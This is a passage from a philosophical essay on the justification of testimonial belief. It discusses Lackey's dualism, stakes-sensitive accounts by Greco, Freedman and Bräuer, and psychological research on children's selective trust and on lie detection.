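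She supports this requirement with a distinction between two ways of satisfying a condition. A chair never lies, but nobody would praise it for honesty, because it has no capacity to lie. Lackey calls this trivial satisfaction. A person who could lie and does not satisfies the condition substantively. Similarly, a hearer deserves no credit for lacking defeaters if he is incapable of having any. (Lackey also uses this distinction to argue that infants are as much of a problem for anti-reductionists as for reductionists.)

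In the last of these cases, a visitor comes to a city where one person tells outsiders the truth and everyone else always deceives them. She asks the truthful person for directions. The directions are reliable, and she has no grounds for doubt. But anyone else would have given her a false answer, so Lackey adds that the hearer's environment must be suitable for receiving reliable testimony.

Burge would still count the visitor as entitled to her belief, and Lackey may disagree less than her formal statement of dualism suggests. She told Marshall that the hearer in a similar case might have a justified true belief that is not knowledge. It would be clearer to treat a suitable environment as a condition only on knowledge.

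### The six conditions

Lackey proposes necessary conditions for a hearer to know something through testimony, or to believe it with justification. She does not claim that they are sufficient.

| Condition | Case that motivates it |
|---|---|
| The hearer believes the claim on the basis of what the speaker said | None; this is what makes the belief testimonial |
| The speaker's statement is reliable, or otherwise likely to lead to truth | The birdwatcher and Ethel; the creationist teacher shows why the condition concerns the statement and not the speaker's belief |
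| The hearer is a reliable or properly functioning recipient of testimony | The compulsive truster and the paranoid hearer |
| The environment is suitable for receiving reliable testimony | The city that deceives outsiders |
| The hearer has no undefeated defeaters, including doubts she ought to have | None; reductionists and anti-reductionists already accept it |
| The hearer has appropriate positive reasons for accepting the statement | The alien's diary |

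Three of the conditions depend entirely on the hearer's beliefs, evidence and abilities. Whether the statement is reliable and the environment suitable depends on facts she may be unable to check. The traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel can check that he seems local and that nothing looks wrong, but this doesn't show her whether he is the only honest man in the city. Dualism therefore only partly answers whether she should believe him *now*. It requires her to have some positive reasons and to watch for defeaters, but whether her belief is justified also depends partly on him.

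### Why weak reasons may be enough

A reductionist thinks the hearer's reasons must be strong, because they have to supply all of the justification. Lackey thinks the speaker's reliability supplies much of the justification, so the hearer's reasons only need to make it "rational, or at least, not irrational" to accept what the speaker says.

Lackey describes three kinds of reasons that could do this. A hearer can learn from experience that some *contexts* are more reliable than others, as an astronomy lecture is more reliable than an astrology lecture. She can learn that some kinds of *report* are more reliable, for example that people are usually right about what they had for dinner but less often right about their children's achievements. She can also learn which kinds of *speaker* to trust, so that she believes an accountant about tax but is wary of a politician talking about an opponent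 during a campaign. None of these requires a record of the particular speaker's past statements.

Sam has no reasons of these kinds, but the traveller has one if the man looks like a local. Lackey believes that reductionists require more than this. She doubts that she has enough evidence to satisfy them when she asks a stranger the way to the Empire State Building, or reads an unfamiliar British newspaper on her first trip to London, although she seems justified in believing what she hears or reads.

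Rosa and Neiva (2016) answer with a dilemma in *Anti-Anti-Reductionist Considerations about the Justification of Testimonial Beliefs*. They imagine Mabel, who is in Porto Alegre for the first time and asks a stranger where she can eat. He tells her there is a restaurant up the stairs on the left.

1. Perhaps Mabel is justified in believing him. But then she has noticed that he answered readily and has a local accent, and the best explanation is that he knows where the restaurant is. These could be good enough reasons for a reductionist.
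2. Perhaps her reasons are too weak, and she is not justified. She can still go up the stairs, because acting as if he were right gives her the best chance of lunch. People may be confusing this practical justification with justification for belief.

Rosa and Neiva add that Mabel may not really believe the stranger. If someone else asked her about restaurants, she would probably say "someone just told me there's one upstairs". And if a second stranger contradicted the first, she would give up the idea at once, whereas real beliefs tend to survive weak evidence against them. The second test seems too strict. Someone who glances at a station clock surely believes what it shows, even if a second clock showing a different time would change her mind. But the dilemma still weakens Lackey's argument, because reductionists can accept either answer about Mabel.

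The deeper disagreement is about whether a speaker's reliability can make up for the weakness of the hearer's reasons. Suppose two travellers ask the way to their hotels, with the same modest evidence about the men they ask. The first man knows the district, while the second is guessing but happens to be right. Lackey would say that only the first traveller's belief is justified. A reductionist could reply that both travellers were equally reasonable and the first was just luckier in whom she asked. This is largely a dispute about what "justified" means, and both sides can accept that only the first traveller knows where her hotel is.

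Dualism also keeps some of the problems that led philosophers to look for an alternative, as Christopoulos (2019) says of hybrid views in general in *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony*. One is independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the positive reasons in a view like Lackey's must not rest on testimony. But most people learned from parents, teachers and books to trust astronomers more than astrologers. Because dualism requires less evidence than reductionism, a hearer's own observations are more likely to be enough, though perhaps not on subjects she cannot observe.

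### Does Sam have a reason to doubt the diary?

Many anti-reductionists would like to agree that Sam should not believe the diary, and to explain this by finding a defeater. Lackey anticipated this and, as Malagutti explains her answer, argued that Sam has only *possible* defeaters. The alien might be a liar, but nothing suggests that she is. Only Sam's lack of evidence against this possibility could make it a reason for doubt. An anti-reductionist who counts a lack of positive evidence as a defeater has conceded that hearers need positive reasons.

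Perrine tries to find a defeater without making this concession. He thinks that Sam ought to doubt the diary because of two facts together:

- he knows that an alien dropped it, and he has no evidence about how reliable aliens are, and
- he has long experience of testimony and knows many of the ways it can go wrong.

The same experience gives Sam reason to believe that far-fetched possibilities like Twenglish are extremely unlikely when the speaker is human, but no reason to believe this about aliens. So he should have doubts about the diary, and these count as a normative defeater by Lackey's own definition.

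Perrine changes the story twice to show that neither fact is enough alone. In one version, Sam finds the diary lying in the forest and assumes a human explorer wrote it. In the other, Sam is a four-year-old who recognises the alien as one from his television programmes but does not know how testimony can go wrong. Perrine thinks Sam gains knowledge in both versions.

In the first version, a reductionist can say that Sam has plenty of evidence about human diaries, so the argument depends on the four-year-old. Lackey would presumably deny that the child knows anything about the tigers, since he has no more positive reason to believe the diary than the adult has. Perrine's verdict also implies that the child, because he is more ignorant, knows something the adult does not. Perrine accepts this, and holds that the standards for relying on a source rise as we learn more about it. That is sensible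 when someone learns that half the clocks in a town are wrong and becomes more careful about them, but the adult Sam has learned nothing about aliens.

Malagutti objects that Perrine uses Sam's experience selectively. Perrine counts Sam's knowledge that humans sometimes lie as a reason to doubt the alien, but does not count his knowledge that they are usually honest as a reason to trust her. In a private exchange that Malagutti reports, Perrine replied that the ways testimony can fail are general possibilities, whereas our rules of thumb about who is reliable apply only to humans. He compared this to nutrition, where we have many generalisations about what is good for humans but none about what is good for aliens.

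This reply seems right. Someone who knows that some berries on Earth are poisonous should be careful about berries on another planet, and knowing which ones are safe on Earth won't help her. Malagutti also objects that drawing the line at humans, rather than at some narrower or wider group, is arbitrary. Anyone who learns from experience faces this problem, so it doesn't count especially against Perrine.

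Malagutti's other objection is harder to answer. If the general possibility of error is a ground for doubt, then every adult has such a ground whenever anyone speaks, and needs positive experience of human speakers to overcome it. Perrine could reply that this possibility is a defeater only when the source is new. But a source stops being new when we acquire experience of it, and that experience is the kind of positive reason Lackey has in mind. So in practice, Perrine's view seems to require almost the same of adults as dualism does. The main exception is people who know little about how testimony goes wrong, which makes his view similar to Fricker's separate rule for young children.

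Perrine and Lackey also disagree less in theory than it first appears, since Perrine counts dualism as a moderate form of non-reductionism. He disagrees with Lackey in defending the stronger claim that testimony can supply enough for knowledge without help from memory or induction.

Other anti-reductionists have difficulty with the alien too. Mona Simion thinks hearers may trust speakers because a social contract commits members of society to honest assertion, and that an alien is outside the contract. Malagutti asks how a hearer can know who is inside it. If she needs evidence that a speaker belongs, Simion has brought back the requirement for positive reasons, and if she may assume it by default, nothing yet excludes the alien. Malagutti concludes that only an account like Burge's, which does not rely on background information about speakers, can deal with the case.

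### How much the hearer contributes

Palermos agrees with most of dualism but thinks that Lackey has underrated the hearer. In a 2007 article, Lackey described a man who gets off a train in an unfamiliar city, asks the first person he sees for directions, and learns the way. She used this case against the view that knowledge is true belief for which the knower deserves the main credit. She argued that the man clearly gains knowledge, but that the person he asked deserves nearly all the credit for it.

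Palermos tells the story about a woman called Jenny and lists what we assume about her. She would not have asked an obvious tourist or believed directions that took her past the city hall if she was in a village, and she would have been cautious if her informant had been vague or shifty. If none of this were true, we would hesitate to say that she knew the way. Following the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, Palermos concludes that a knower must deserve *significant* credit for being right, but not necessarily the largest share.

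Palermos seems to be right, and Lackey's own conditions support him. She denies that the compulsive truster gains knowledge, even when he happens to meet a reliable speaker and believes something true. He lacks only the ability to respond to warning signs, so that ability must matter to whether a hearer gains knowledge. It is harder to say how much credit Jenny deserves. If people are poor at telling honest informants from dishonest ones, she may owe her success mostly to the honesty of the people in the city, as Herbert suggested about hearers in general.

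### What invented cases can settle

Gelfert complains that readers fill in whatever a case leaves out, and he illustrates this with an example of Coady's. Coady has lost his telephone bill and rings the company. An anonymous voice tells him that he owes $165 by 15 June, and he believes it without considering whether the speaker is reliable. Coady offers this as a clear case of trust without inference. But he mentions that the amount was within tolerable limits and that the speaker did not sound hesitant or suspicious. Without changing the story, Fricker reads these details as evidence that he was monitoring the speaker all along.

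Kenyon observes that both miss the most important evidence, which is that Coady rang the telephone company. Coady chose a source whose staff could look up his bill, so it hardly matters that he did not know the speaker's name.

Jonathan Adler tried to exclude evidence of this kind by defining a "null setting" for studying testimony. The statement must be brief, with no other witnesses to confirm it, and the hearer's belief must continue to rest on it. The speaker must be a stranger whom the hearer does not regard as an expert, and must not be under professional demands for accuracy, which rules out the telephone company. Adler explains in an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this last condition is meant to isolate the trust that comes from the norms of conversation alone. Gelfert thinks that asking a stranger for directions is almost the only real situation that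 comes close to meeting all the conditions. Fricker admits that her intuitions about testimony are "wildly volatile" from one case to the next.

Gelfert does not discuss the alien's diary, and Lackey is less exposed to his complaint than Coady is, because she says that Sam knows nothing about aliens rather than leaving this open. But readers can still add assumptions of their own, for example that an alien who writes English must have learned it from humans and so probably uses "not" as we do. That would be a small positive reason to believe the diary, and a reader who has it in mind may judge Sam more kindly than Lackey does.

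Anti-reductionists claim that hearers without defeaters are *always* justified, so one clear exception refutes the claim, however strange the exception is. Gelfert's point about missing context is therefore not decisive against using the diary as a counterexample. It is a much better objection to drawing conclusions about ordinary hearers from the diary, because Lackey's three kinds of reasons are so easy to acquire that hardly any adult is ever in Sam's position. Even if the case shows that hearers need *some* positive reason, it doesn't show how much they need, or whether the blogger's reader has it.

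For questions like that, Gelfert recommends using fuller stories and looking at settings with known rules and procedures, such as courtrooms, contract negotiations and meetings between parents and teachers. The blogger's case would be much easier to judge if we knew what he was writing about, how he could have found it out, and whether anyone would notice if he was wrong.

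## Accounts on which the standard varies with the situation

Some philosophers think details like these also change how much a hearer needs before she may believe what she is told. If you ask a passer-by the time, you can surely just believe the answer, but a surgeon who consults a colleague before a dangerous operation seems to need some reason to think the colleague is right. Both cases come from Bräuer's *Looking Beyond Reductionism and Anti-Reductionism* (2018). John Greco presents the same problem as a dilemma in *Testimonial Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, where any theory can seem bound to make knowledge from testimony either too hard or too easy to get.

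Greco, Karyn Freedman and Bräuer all respond by letting the standard vary, but they disagree about what it varies with. To compare them, suppose a tenant has just moved into a flat, and both her neighbour and a toxicologist tell her that the tap water is unsafe to drink.

### Greco's two roles for testimony

Greco builds on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good sources of information. He applies it to what he calls epistemic communities, which are groups of people who cooperate on practical tasks that require information and who share standards for when information is good enough to act on. Research teams and families are examples, and most people belong to several such communities.

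Greco (2015), in *What is Transmission?*, distinguishes between acquiring information that is new to such a community and distributing information it already has to the members who need it. Acquisition calls for strict standards, to keep errors out. Distribution can have looser standards, because someone has already checked the information and the main aim is to get it to people easily. Greco compares this to a military base, which is harder to get into than to move around in.

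Testimony can serve either to distribute information or to acquire it. A doctor who tells a patient that his test results are negative and a city clerk who tells a resident where to recycle plastic bottles are both distributing information. But when a used-car salesman says that a car has never been in an accident, the customer has to decide whether to accept new information. Greco says that testimony *transmits* knowledge if the speaker knows the claim, the hearer believes it on the speaker's word, and both satisfy the norms for distribution. It *generates* knowledge if the hearer believes the claim on the speaker's word and satisfies the stricter norms for acquisition. Greco does not spell out the norms, though he says that even those for distribution may require something of the hearer.

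On this account, how much vetting the tenant must do depends on how the warning reached her. If the water company has warned every household and the neighbour is telling someone who missed the notice, he is distributing information and she may believe him with little effort. If he has noticed an odd taste and is the first to mention it, she has to vet him. A toxicologist who reports the city's own test results is in much the same position as the doctor, while one who works for a firm that sells water filters is closer to the car salesman. It seems right that the tenant may sometimes trust her neighbour more readily than an expert, as this account implies.

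But she may not know which situation she is in. Greco can reply that she doesn't need to, because he thinks whether a hearer gains knowledge depends partly on her social surroundings, which she cannot discover by reflection. This reply does not help her decide whether to believe the neighbour. If she asks the neighbour where he heard it, she is collecting the positive reasons that reductionists want.

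Croce (2022), in *On testimonial knowledge and its functions*, objects that the boundaries of a community are too unclear. If a whole city is one community, a detective should be able to take a witness's word, because the witness is only distributing information to a fellow member. If a class of pupils is its own community, their teacher is an outsider, and the pupils should vet her claim that France is in Europe. Greco could let the task at hand fix the boundary, but people carry information from one task to another. Croce imagines an estate agent, Chloe, who learns from a colleague that people from a client's region dislike long negotiations. She tells her partner David, who is selling his company to traders from that region. At work she may believe her colleague by default, but at home she is the gatekeeper and should have checked. Perhaps she may believe the claim but should check it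 before telling David. That sounds sensible, but it implies that a claim can count as knowledge in her office and still be too poorly supported to share with her family.

Croce has two further cases that seem more damaging. In the first, James is hosting a poker night when a stranger arrives and says her name is Liv. Nobody there knew this, so he is acquiring information, yet he can simply believe her. In the second, a cancer specialist runs into the surgeon who removed her patient's tumour, and he tells her that no chemotherapy is needed. We can suppose that the surgical team has already discussed the outcome and filed a report, so he is distributing information. But she ought to have some evidence that he is a good judge of chemotherapy before she believes him.

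Greco's distinction gives the wrong standard in both cases. The cases differ because people know their own names, while a surgeon may well be wrong about chemotherapy, a difference close to Fricker's division by subject matter. They also differ because a mistake about chemotherapy could kill the patient.

### Freedman on the risk of error

In *Testimony and Epistemic Risk*, Freedman (2014) holds that a person is justified in believing a claim if and only if her evidence supports it in proportion to her interest in it, meaning how much it matters to her. The more it matters, the more she risks if she believes it and is wrong, and the more evidence she needs.

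Suppose two people hear a news report that British Airways pilots are on strike. One has no plans to fly, and the other has a ticket to London for her best friend's wedding the following weekend. Freedman says that the report may be enough to justify the first person in believing it, but that the wedding guest should suspend judgment. The guest has no duty to investigate further, but she would not be justified in believing the report unless she did.

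Freedman also counts emotional interests. She imagines having once admired the philosopher George Santayana and then hearing that he was anti-Semitic. Nothing she plans to do depends on this, but she badly hopes it is false. Freedman concludes that she needs more evidence than an equally well-informed listener who doesn't care.

Freedman's account is probably least convincing where she says that the risk in believing a claim rises when it would be bad to believe it if it were false. An admirer of Santayana might hate to think ill of him wrongly but not mind thinking well of him wrongly, so she would need more evidence for bad news about him than for good. Freedman denies that this is wishful thinking, because an interest affects only how much evidence a claim needs and never settles whether it is true. But asking for extra evidence whenever we hope that something is false is a familiar way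 of avoiding unwelcome conclusions.

Freedman, who calls her view the Dependence Account, sides with the reductionists because she thinks a hearer always needs evidence. But she thinks that when little is at stake, the speaker's assertion can be enough evidence, since he has committed himself to its truth. In such cases a hearer with no grounds for doubt may believe a bare statement, as anti-reductionists say. Freedman also thinks reductionism is badly named, because the further evidence a hearer gathers can include more testimony.

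If the tenant drinks only bottled water, her neighbour's word may justify her in believing that the tap water is unsafe. If she uses tap water to make her baby's formula, her neighbour's word probably doesn't, though a toxicologist's might. So the tenant with more to fear from the water may be unjustified in believing a warning that someone with nothing to fear could accept.

Christopoulos divides how safe a setting seems (how hard it would be to go wrong there) by how much the hearer has at stake. On his account, she needs positive reasons only if the result is below some threshold. If her stakes double, the setting has to seem twice as safe for her to go on trusting people by default.

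### Bräuer's presumption for ordinary cases

Bräuer also starts from Craig, and argues that people's need for good informants gives rise to a norm governing how they exchange information. The norm and the hearer's rough understanding of it give her a presumptive right to believe what she is told in most cases. In a high-risk situation that right is too weak, and she needs reasons of the kind reductionists ask for, which show that this speaker is especially competent.

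It makes sense that an ordinary norm would stop applying at some point. A passer-by who tells you the time doesn't know why you want it, so he will be about as careful as most people's purposes require. If you are timing an experiment, you can't assume he was careful enough.

Bräuer divides cases by risk rather than by subject, as Fricker does. If a passer-by remarks that a church tower dates from the fourteenth century, Fricker requires the hearer to have some evidence that he knows about churches. Bräuer lets the hearer just believe him, because little depends on whether he is right. The verdicts would be reversed if a nurse asked a colleague when he last gave a patient a dangerous drug. Fricker would let the nurse believe the answer by default, because it concerns a recent event in the colleague's own life, but Bräuer would require some evidence because the risk is high.

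Bräuer would presumably let the tenant believe her neighbour when she is choosing what to drink with dinner. But if she ran a clinic that would have to cancel patients' treatment because of unsafe water, she would need reasons to think the speaker especially competent. The toxicologist's profession would be a good reason if the tenant had evidence of it and if the toxicologist's expertise covered drinking water, since a specialist in snake venom may know no more about the water than the neighbour does.

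One could object that this is just reductionism for hard cases. In high-risk situations Bräuer asks for much the same evidence as Fricker. Even in ordinary ones, the hearer's understanding of the norm looks like a positive reason, and Fricker treats knowledge of such a norm as part of the hearer's evidence. Croce makes a similar point against Greco. A client who believes her accountant about a change in tax law usually has some experience of accountants, or at least knows that other clients and colleagues check on them. Anti-reductionists can accommodate the hard cases just as easily by pointing to defeaters, such as a job applicant's motive to exaggerate or the fact that the surgeon was talking about something outside his field.

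Croce seems to be right that the traditional views can explain Greco's cases without his distinction. Freedman's cases are harder to explain this way, because having a lot at stake is not a defeater. The wedding guest's ticket gives her no reason to think the report is false. So Freedman claims, as neither traditional view does, that two people with the same evidence and no defeaters can differ in what they are justified in believing.

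### Whether stakes can bear on justification

Many philosophers would reject that claim because they think justification depends only on what bears on whether a belief is true. Suppose the wedding is postponed and the guest no longer cares about the flight. Freedman's account implies that she may now be justified in believing that there is a strike, although she has learned nothing new about the pilots.

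A simpler explanation is that both listeners are justified in being, say, 85 per cent confident that there is a strike. That is enough for a passing remark but not for giving up a ticket to a friend's wedding. On this explanation, the listeners differ only in what they should do. The guest might be justified in believing that there is a strike and still be unwise to act on it. Rosa and Neiva made the same distinction between believing and acting in Mabel's case.

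Freedman says that she is not describing a practical failing. Her best argument is that we can never work out from the evidence how much evidence is enough. Being 85 per cent confident of a claim doesn't settle whether to believe it outright, so something else has to set the threshold, and she thinks the hearer's interests do. But the threshold could be the same for everyone, perhaps the level people generally need from their informants. The disagreement also matters less if we ask how confident the guest should be, since Freedman agrees that having an interest in a claim is no reason to think it true or false.

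### When both mistakes are costly

Freedman measures risk by the harm of believing something false, and leaves out the harm of failing to believe something true. If the guest wrongly believes that there is a strike, she may cancel her trip and miss the wedding, but she may also miss it if she dismisses a true report and gets stuck at the airport. She can't work out from the stakes alone whether to lean toward believing the report or doubting it.

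Someone who can wait may reasonably suspend judgment, but the tenant has to feed her baby today and must decide whether to use the water. To decide, she needs a rough probability *p* that the water is unsafe, the harm *A* of avoiding it needlessly, and the harm *D* of drinking it if it is unsafe. She should avoid the water if *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *D*). The figures below are invented.

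| Who has to decide | Cost of avoiding safe water | Cost of using unsafe water | Avoid it if the probability that it is unsafe is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant who can buy bottled water | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Clinic that would have to cancel treatment | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Clinic with twice as many patients | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The tenant should buy bottled water on her neighbour's word even if she thinks he is probably wrong. Her high stakes make weak testimony more worth acting on, although on Freedman's account they can make her belief in it unjustified. The clinics should stop using the water only if the warning is more likely to be true than false. Doubling the number of patients doubles the harm from either mistake, so the threshold stays the same.

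The value of finding out whether a claim is true does grow with the stakes. If the warning is as likely to be true as false, a perfect test of the water would save the smaller clinic 25 on average and the larger one 50. This may be why it seems so important for the surgeon to check that the colleague is competent. But if the patient is quickly getting worse, ignoring the colleague's advice could be as dangerous as following it.

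Christopoulos's ratio has the same limitation as Freedman's account, since a single figure for stakes does not show which mistake would be worse. Greco faces a version of this problem too. He says in *The Framework Presented* (2020) that the dominant concern in acquiring information is quality control. Residents who reject every unvetted report will also reject the first true warning about contaminated water, a new disease or AI. How strict they should be depends on how many such warnings are false and how bad it would be to miss a true one.

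## What psychology shows about trust

How strict a hearer should be depends partly on how often people say false things and how well she can tell when they do. Philosophers on both sides have relied on psychological guesses. Reid thought children are the most trusting, and Fricker thought insincere speakers usually give themselves away. Psychologists have tested Reid's idea by letting preschool children choose whom to believe, and Fricker's by asking adults to pick out liars.

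### Children choosing whom to believe

In 2004 Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris let three- and four-year-olds watch two people name familiar objects. One named them correctly and the other made mistakes, such as calling a ball a shoe. The two then gave different names to an object the children had never seen. Children who could say which speaker had made the mistakes tended to accept the name given by the accurate speaker. Other experimenters have found the same preference, and *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes this kind of experiment as the classic way to study how children choose whom to trust. In some versions the child chooses whom to ask before hearing any answer, as *Development of strategic social information seeking* explains, and in others she hears both answers and chooses between them.

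In a 2007 study, Elisabeth Pasquini, Kathleen Corriveau, Koenig and Harris varied how often speakers made mistakes. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker even when one had been right 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Three-year-olds did so only if one speaker had been right every time. The younger children seem to have distrusted anyone who made a single mistake, while the older ones compared how often each speaker was wrong, much as Hume would have advised.

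Children also respond to who the speaker is. When two speakers have been equally accurate, children favour the one who has a native accent or shares their gender. Accent may be a sensible guide to words, since a native speaker probably knows what local people call things. *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants* reports a bias that is harder to defend. But the same article cites evidence that past accuracy outweighs age and accent when these cues conflict with it.

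In a 2010 study, Vikram Jaswal and colleagues found much less caution among three-year-olds. An adult told the children that a sticker was in one place when it was in another. They looked where she said, found nothing, and kept following her false directions on later turns. Other children, who saw her silently mark the wrong place with an arrow, soon learned to look in the opposite place. So these children could learn from being misled, but found it much harder when someone had misled them in words.

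The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if we compare the tasks. A child who hears two names for one object has to choose one, so a slight preference for the accurate speaker is enough. Jaswal's children heard only one speaker and had to reject what she said. *Epistemology for Beginners* suggests that young children may understand that statements can be false but be too trusting to treat them as false. Their trust has limits, though. According to *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, children can disbelieve a statement that conflicts with what they see, and in another experiment a single encounter with an adult's unreliability reversed their initial trust.

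A child may also say something she doesn't believe. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested an experimenter's surprising claim and found that it was false, but 43 per cent of them still endorsed it with one type of experimenter and 29 per cent with another. They may have been trying to be polite, though politeness is a weaker explanation for Jaswal's children, who were looking for a sticker they presumably wanted.

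Reid was therefore right that young children are very trusting, but by the age of three they already make distinctions between speakers.

### Whether young children can have reasons

A mother tells her toddler that the dog is asleep upstairs. The toddler seems justified in believing it, although she has never considered whether her mother is reliable. The philosopher Robert Audi and others have used such cases against reductionism. Iizuka (2024), in *Implications for the Testimonial Reductionism/Anti-Reductionism Debate from Psychological Studies of Selective Trust*, sets out the argument roughly as follows.

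1. According to reductionism, a hearer is justified in believing a report only if she has positive reasons to accept it.
2. Young children lack the cognitive capacity to have such reasons.
3. So reductionism implies that young children are never justified in believing what people tell them.
4. But they sometimes are, so reductionism is false.

Lackey (2005), in *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection*, replied that if this argument works against reductionism, a similar one works against anti-reductionism. She argues that if children are too immature to have reasons for believing someone, they must also be too immature to have reasons against it. A toddler who cannot recognise a reason for doubt is therefore free of defeaters only trivially, and Lackey thinks that is not enough to justify the toddler's belief.

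Iizuka describes two ways an anti-reductionist could answer. One is to relax the condition about defeaters. Suppose a child dislikes her aunt and decides, for no other reason, that her aunt is always wrong. Some philosophers argue that such a groundless doubt does not affect the justification for believing the aunt. On this view, the child would only have to respond to doubts she ought to have.

The other answer is that children *can* respond to such doubts. The experiments are relevant here because a child who stops trusting someone after a few mistakes is sensitive to a reason for doubt. Iizuka points out that this is a weak sense of "considering reasons", since the child may have no concept of reliability and may be unable to explain her choice. These studies cannot settle the matter for anyone who thinks considering reasons requires those abilities.

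The experiments seem to help both sides about equally, as we would expect from Lackey's reply. A child who can keep track of who has been wrong can also keep track of who has been right, and a good record is a positive reason to believe a speaker. The experiments also support Shogenji's suggestion that children gain evidence about speakers as they learn to talk, since the children were tracking whether speakers named things accurately.

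But most of this evidence comes from children aged three and over, and much younger children learn from what people say. An infant may be able to reject a statement that conflicts with what she sees before she can form opinions about speakers. If so, she would have some capacity for defeaters but not the positive reasons that reductionists require, which would give anti-reductionism a modest advantage. An anti-reductionist could also deny that the infant needs either capacity. The comparison with the chair shows that she deserves no credit for lacking doubts, but on Burge's view a hearer doesn't have to earn her entitlement.

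### Catching liars

When researchers asked 4,840 people in 75 countries how they can tell that someone is lying, nearly two-thirds said that liars avoid eye contact. In *Deception detection research*, Graham finds that Fricker, Lackey and Goldberg make similar assumptions about how liars behave, as does Hume when he remarks that we distrust witnesses who hesitate or protest too much.

In the usual experiment, volunteers make true and false statements, about half of each, and other people judge which are which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo 2006) combined the results from 206 documents, with 24,483 judges. On average the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61 per cent of the truths and 47 per cent of the lies.

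Graham reports that people's average accuracy at detecting lies hardly changed with the speaker's motivation or with whether he had planned the lie. Police officers and judges did about as well as students. It also made little difference whether people read a statement, heard it or watched it on video. So someone who reads an article probably loses very little by not seeing the author's face.

One reason for these results is that liars leave few signs to find. Eye contact turns out to have no connection with lying. Dilated pupils and a higher voice may have a slight one, but the evidence comes from only a few studies. Graham compares using these signs to guessing a person's sex from height: men are taller on average, but knowing that one of two people is taller doesn't tell you that he is a man. Meanwhile, people rely on impressions that can be unfair to honest speakers. *Why do lie-catchers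 fail?* (2011) combined 153 samples and found a correlation of 0.59 between judging that someone was deceptive and finding them incompetent. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.)

Fricker objects in *Unreliable Testimony* that students who are paid to misdescribe a film are not really lying, because they have nothing to gain by it and no reason to feel guilty or fear discovery. The worry is reasonable, but some of the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined used real police interviews, and the psychologist Timothy Levine designed an experiment in which students had something to gain by lying and reason to feel guilty and fear discovery.

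Levine had each student play a trivia game for cash with a partner who was secretly working for him. Partway through, someone called the experimenter out of the room to deal with an emergency, and the partner suggested looking at the answers in a folder nearby. Of the first 126 students, 30 cheated. When an interviewer later asked whether they had, 12 confessed and 18 lied. Levine also persuaded seven honest students to record false confessions.

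He then showed 27 of the interviews to 127 other students.

| What the student said | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| True denial | 56% |
| False denial | 53% |
| True confession | 95% |
| False confession | 12% |

The judges were hardly better than chance at telling true denials from false ones. They did extremely well with true confessions, but only because they believed nearly all confessions, including false ones. Believing confessions is a sensible policy, since people rarely confess to something they haven't done. Like Fricker's and Lipton's explanations, it relies on a speaker's likely motives rather than on how he looks.

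In later work Levine found that some people seem honest and others seem dishonest, whether or not they are telling the truth. He also found that a few people blush, laugh or cannot finish the sentence when they lie, and everyone catches them. Graham adds that people who know they are bad at lying may choose not to lie, so most of the lies we hear would come from good liars.

### Belief by default

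According to Levine's truth-default theory, people ordinarily take others to be honest without considering whether they might be lying. They start to consider it when prompted by something such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with what they already know. Levine thinks this default usually serves people well, because most statements are honest.

The best-known evidence about how often people lie comes from diaries. In 1996 Bella DePaulo and colleagues asked 77 students and 70 other adults to record every lie they told for a week. The students reported about two a day and the other adults about one. An adult who makes only a hundred statements a day and lies in one of them is still sincere in 99 per cent. People may not admit to all their lies, though later surveys that asked people how many lies they had told have given similar averages.

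People differ greatly in how often they lie. When Kim Serota and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults, the mean was 1.65 lies a day, but most people told hardly any and a few told a great many. In the diaries, people lied mainly about their feelings, achievements and activities. So a hearer should be careful about applying the overall average to a particular speaker or subject. The average also doesn't count honest mistakes.

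The high rate of honesty changes what the 54 per cent means. In nearly all the experiments half of the statements were lies, so someone who believed everything would be right half the time. Where only one statement in a hundred was a lie, the same person would be right about 99 per cent of the time. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data for this effect of the even split.

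The psychologist Daniel Gilbert defended a more radical claim, that people cannot understand a statement without at first believing it, and need further effort to reject it. In a 1990 experiment, he and his colleagues taught volunteers the supposed meanings of foreign words and told them after each one whether it was true or false. Sometimes a tone interrupted the volunteers as they took this in. The interruption made them more likely to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true ones as false.

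In a 1993 experiment, volunteers read crime reports in which the false statements appeared in red. Readers distracted by another task recommended about eleven years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse, and about six when they made it look milder. Among undistracted readers, the difference was only about a year.

Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, points out that Fricker admits her approach is legitimate only if understanding a statement does not compel the hearer to believe it. Gilbert's evidence could therefore be a serious problem for her. Michaelian considers that evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and two studies support his caution. Uri Hasson and colleagues found in 2005 that the effect disappeared when learning that a statement was false told people something useful. Tobias Richter and colleagues found in 2009 that people could reject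 false statements quickly, even when distracted, if they knew enough about the subject.

Belief does not seem to follow automatically from understanding. Even if it did, a hearer could give up the belief a moment later, and we could still ask whether she was justified in keeping it. More worryingly, someone who is tired or distracted, and knows little about a subject, may remember a claim as true after learning that it was false.

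### Monitoring compared with blind trust

Michaelian uses the lie-detection results to compare a hearer who monitors speakers, as Fricker advises, with one who believes everyone unless she already has grounds for doubt. He argues for comparing them by the share of accepted statements that are sincere, rather than by overall accuracy, because a hearer who thinks someone is lying forms no belief.

In the studies Michaelian relies on, people accepted 77.9 per cent of sincere statements and 65.1 per cent of lies. If *s* is the share of all statements that are sincere, then the share of accepted statements that are sincere is

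0.779*s* / (0.779*s* + 0.651(1 − *s*)).

For a hearer who believes everyone, it is just *s*. The table applies his figures to 1,000 statements.

| Sincere statements, as a share of all | Sincere share of what a monitoring hearer believes | Lies she avoids believing | Sincere statements she wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 175 | 111 |
| 75% | 78% | 87 | 166 |
| 90% | 92% | 35 | 199 |
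| 98% | 98% | 7 | 217 |

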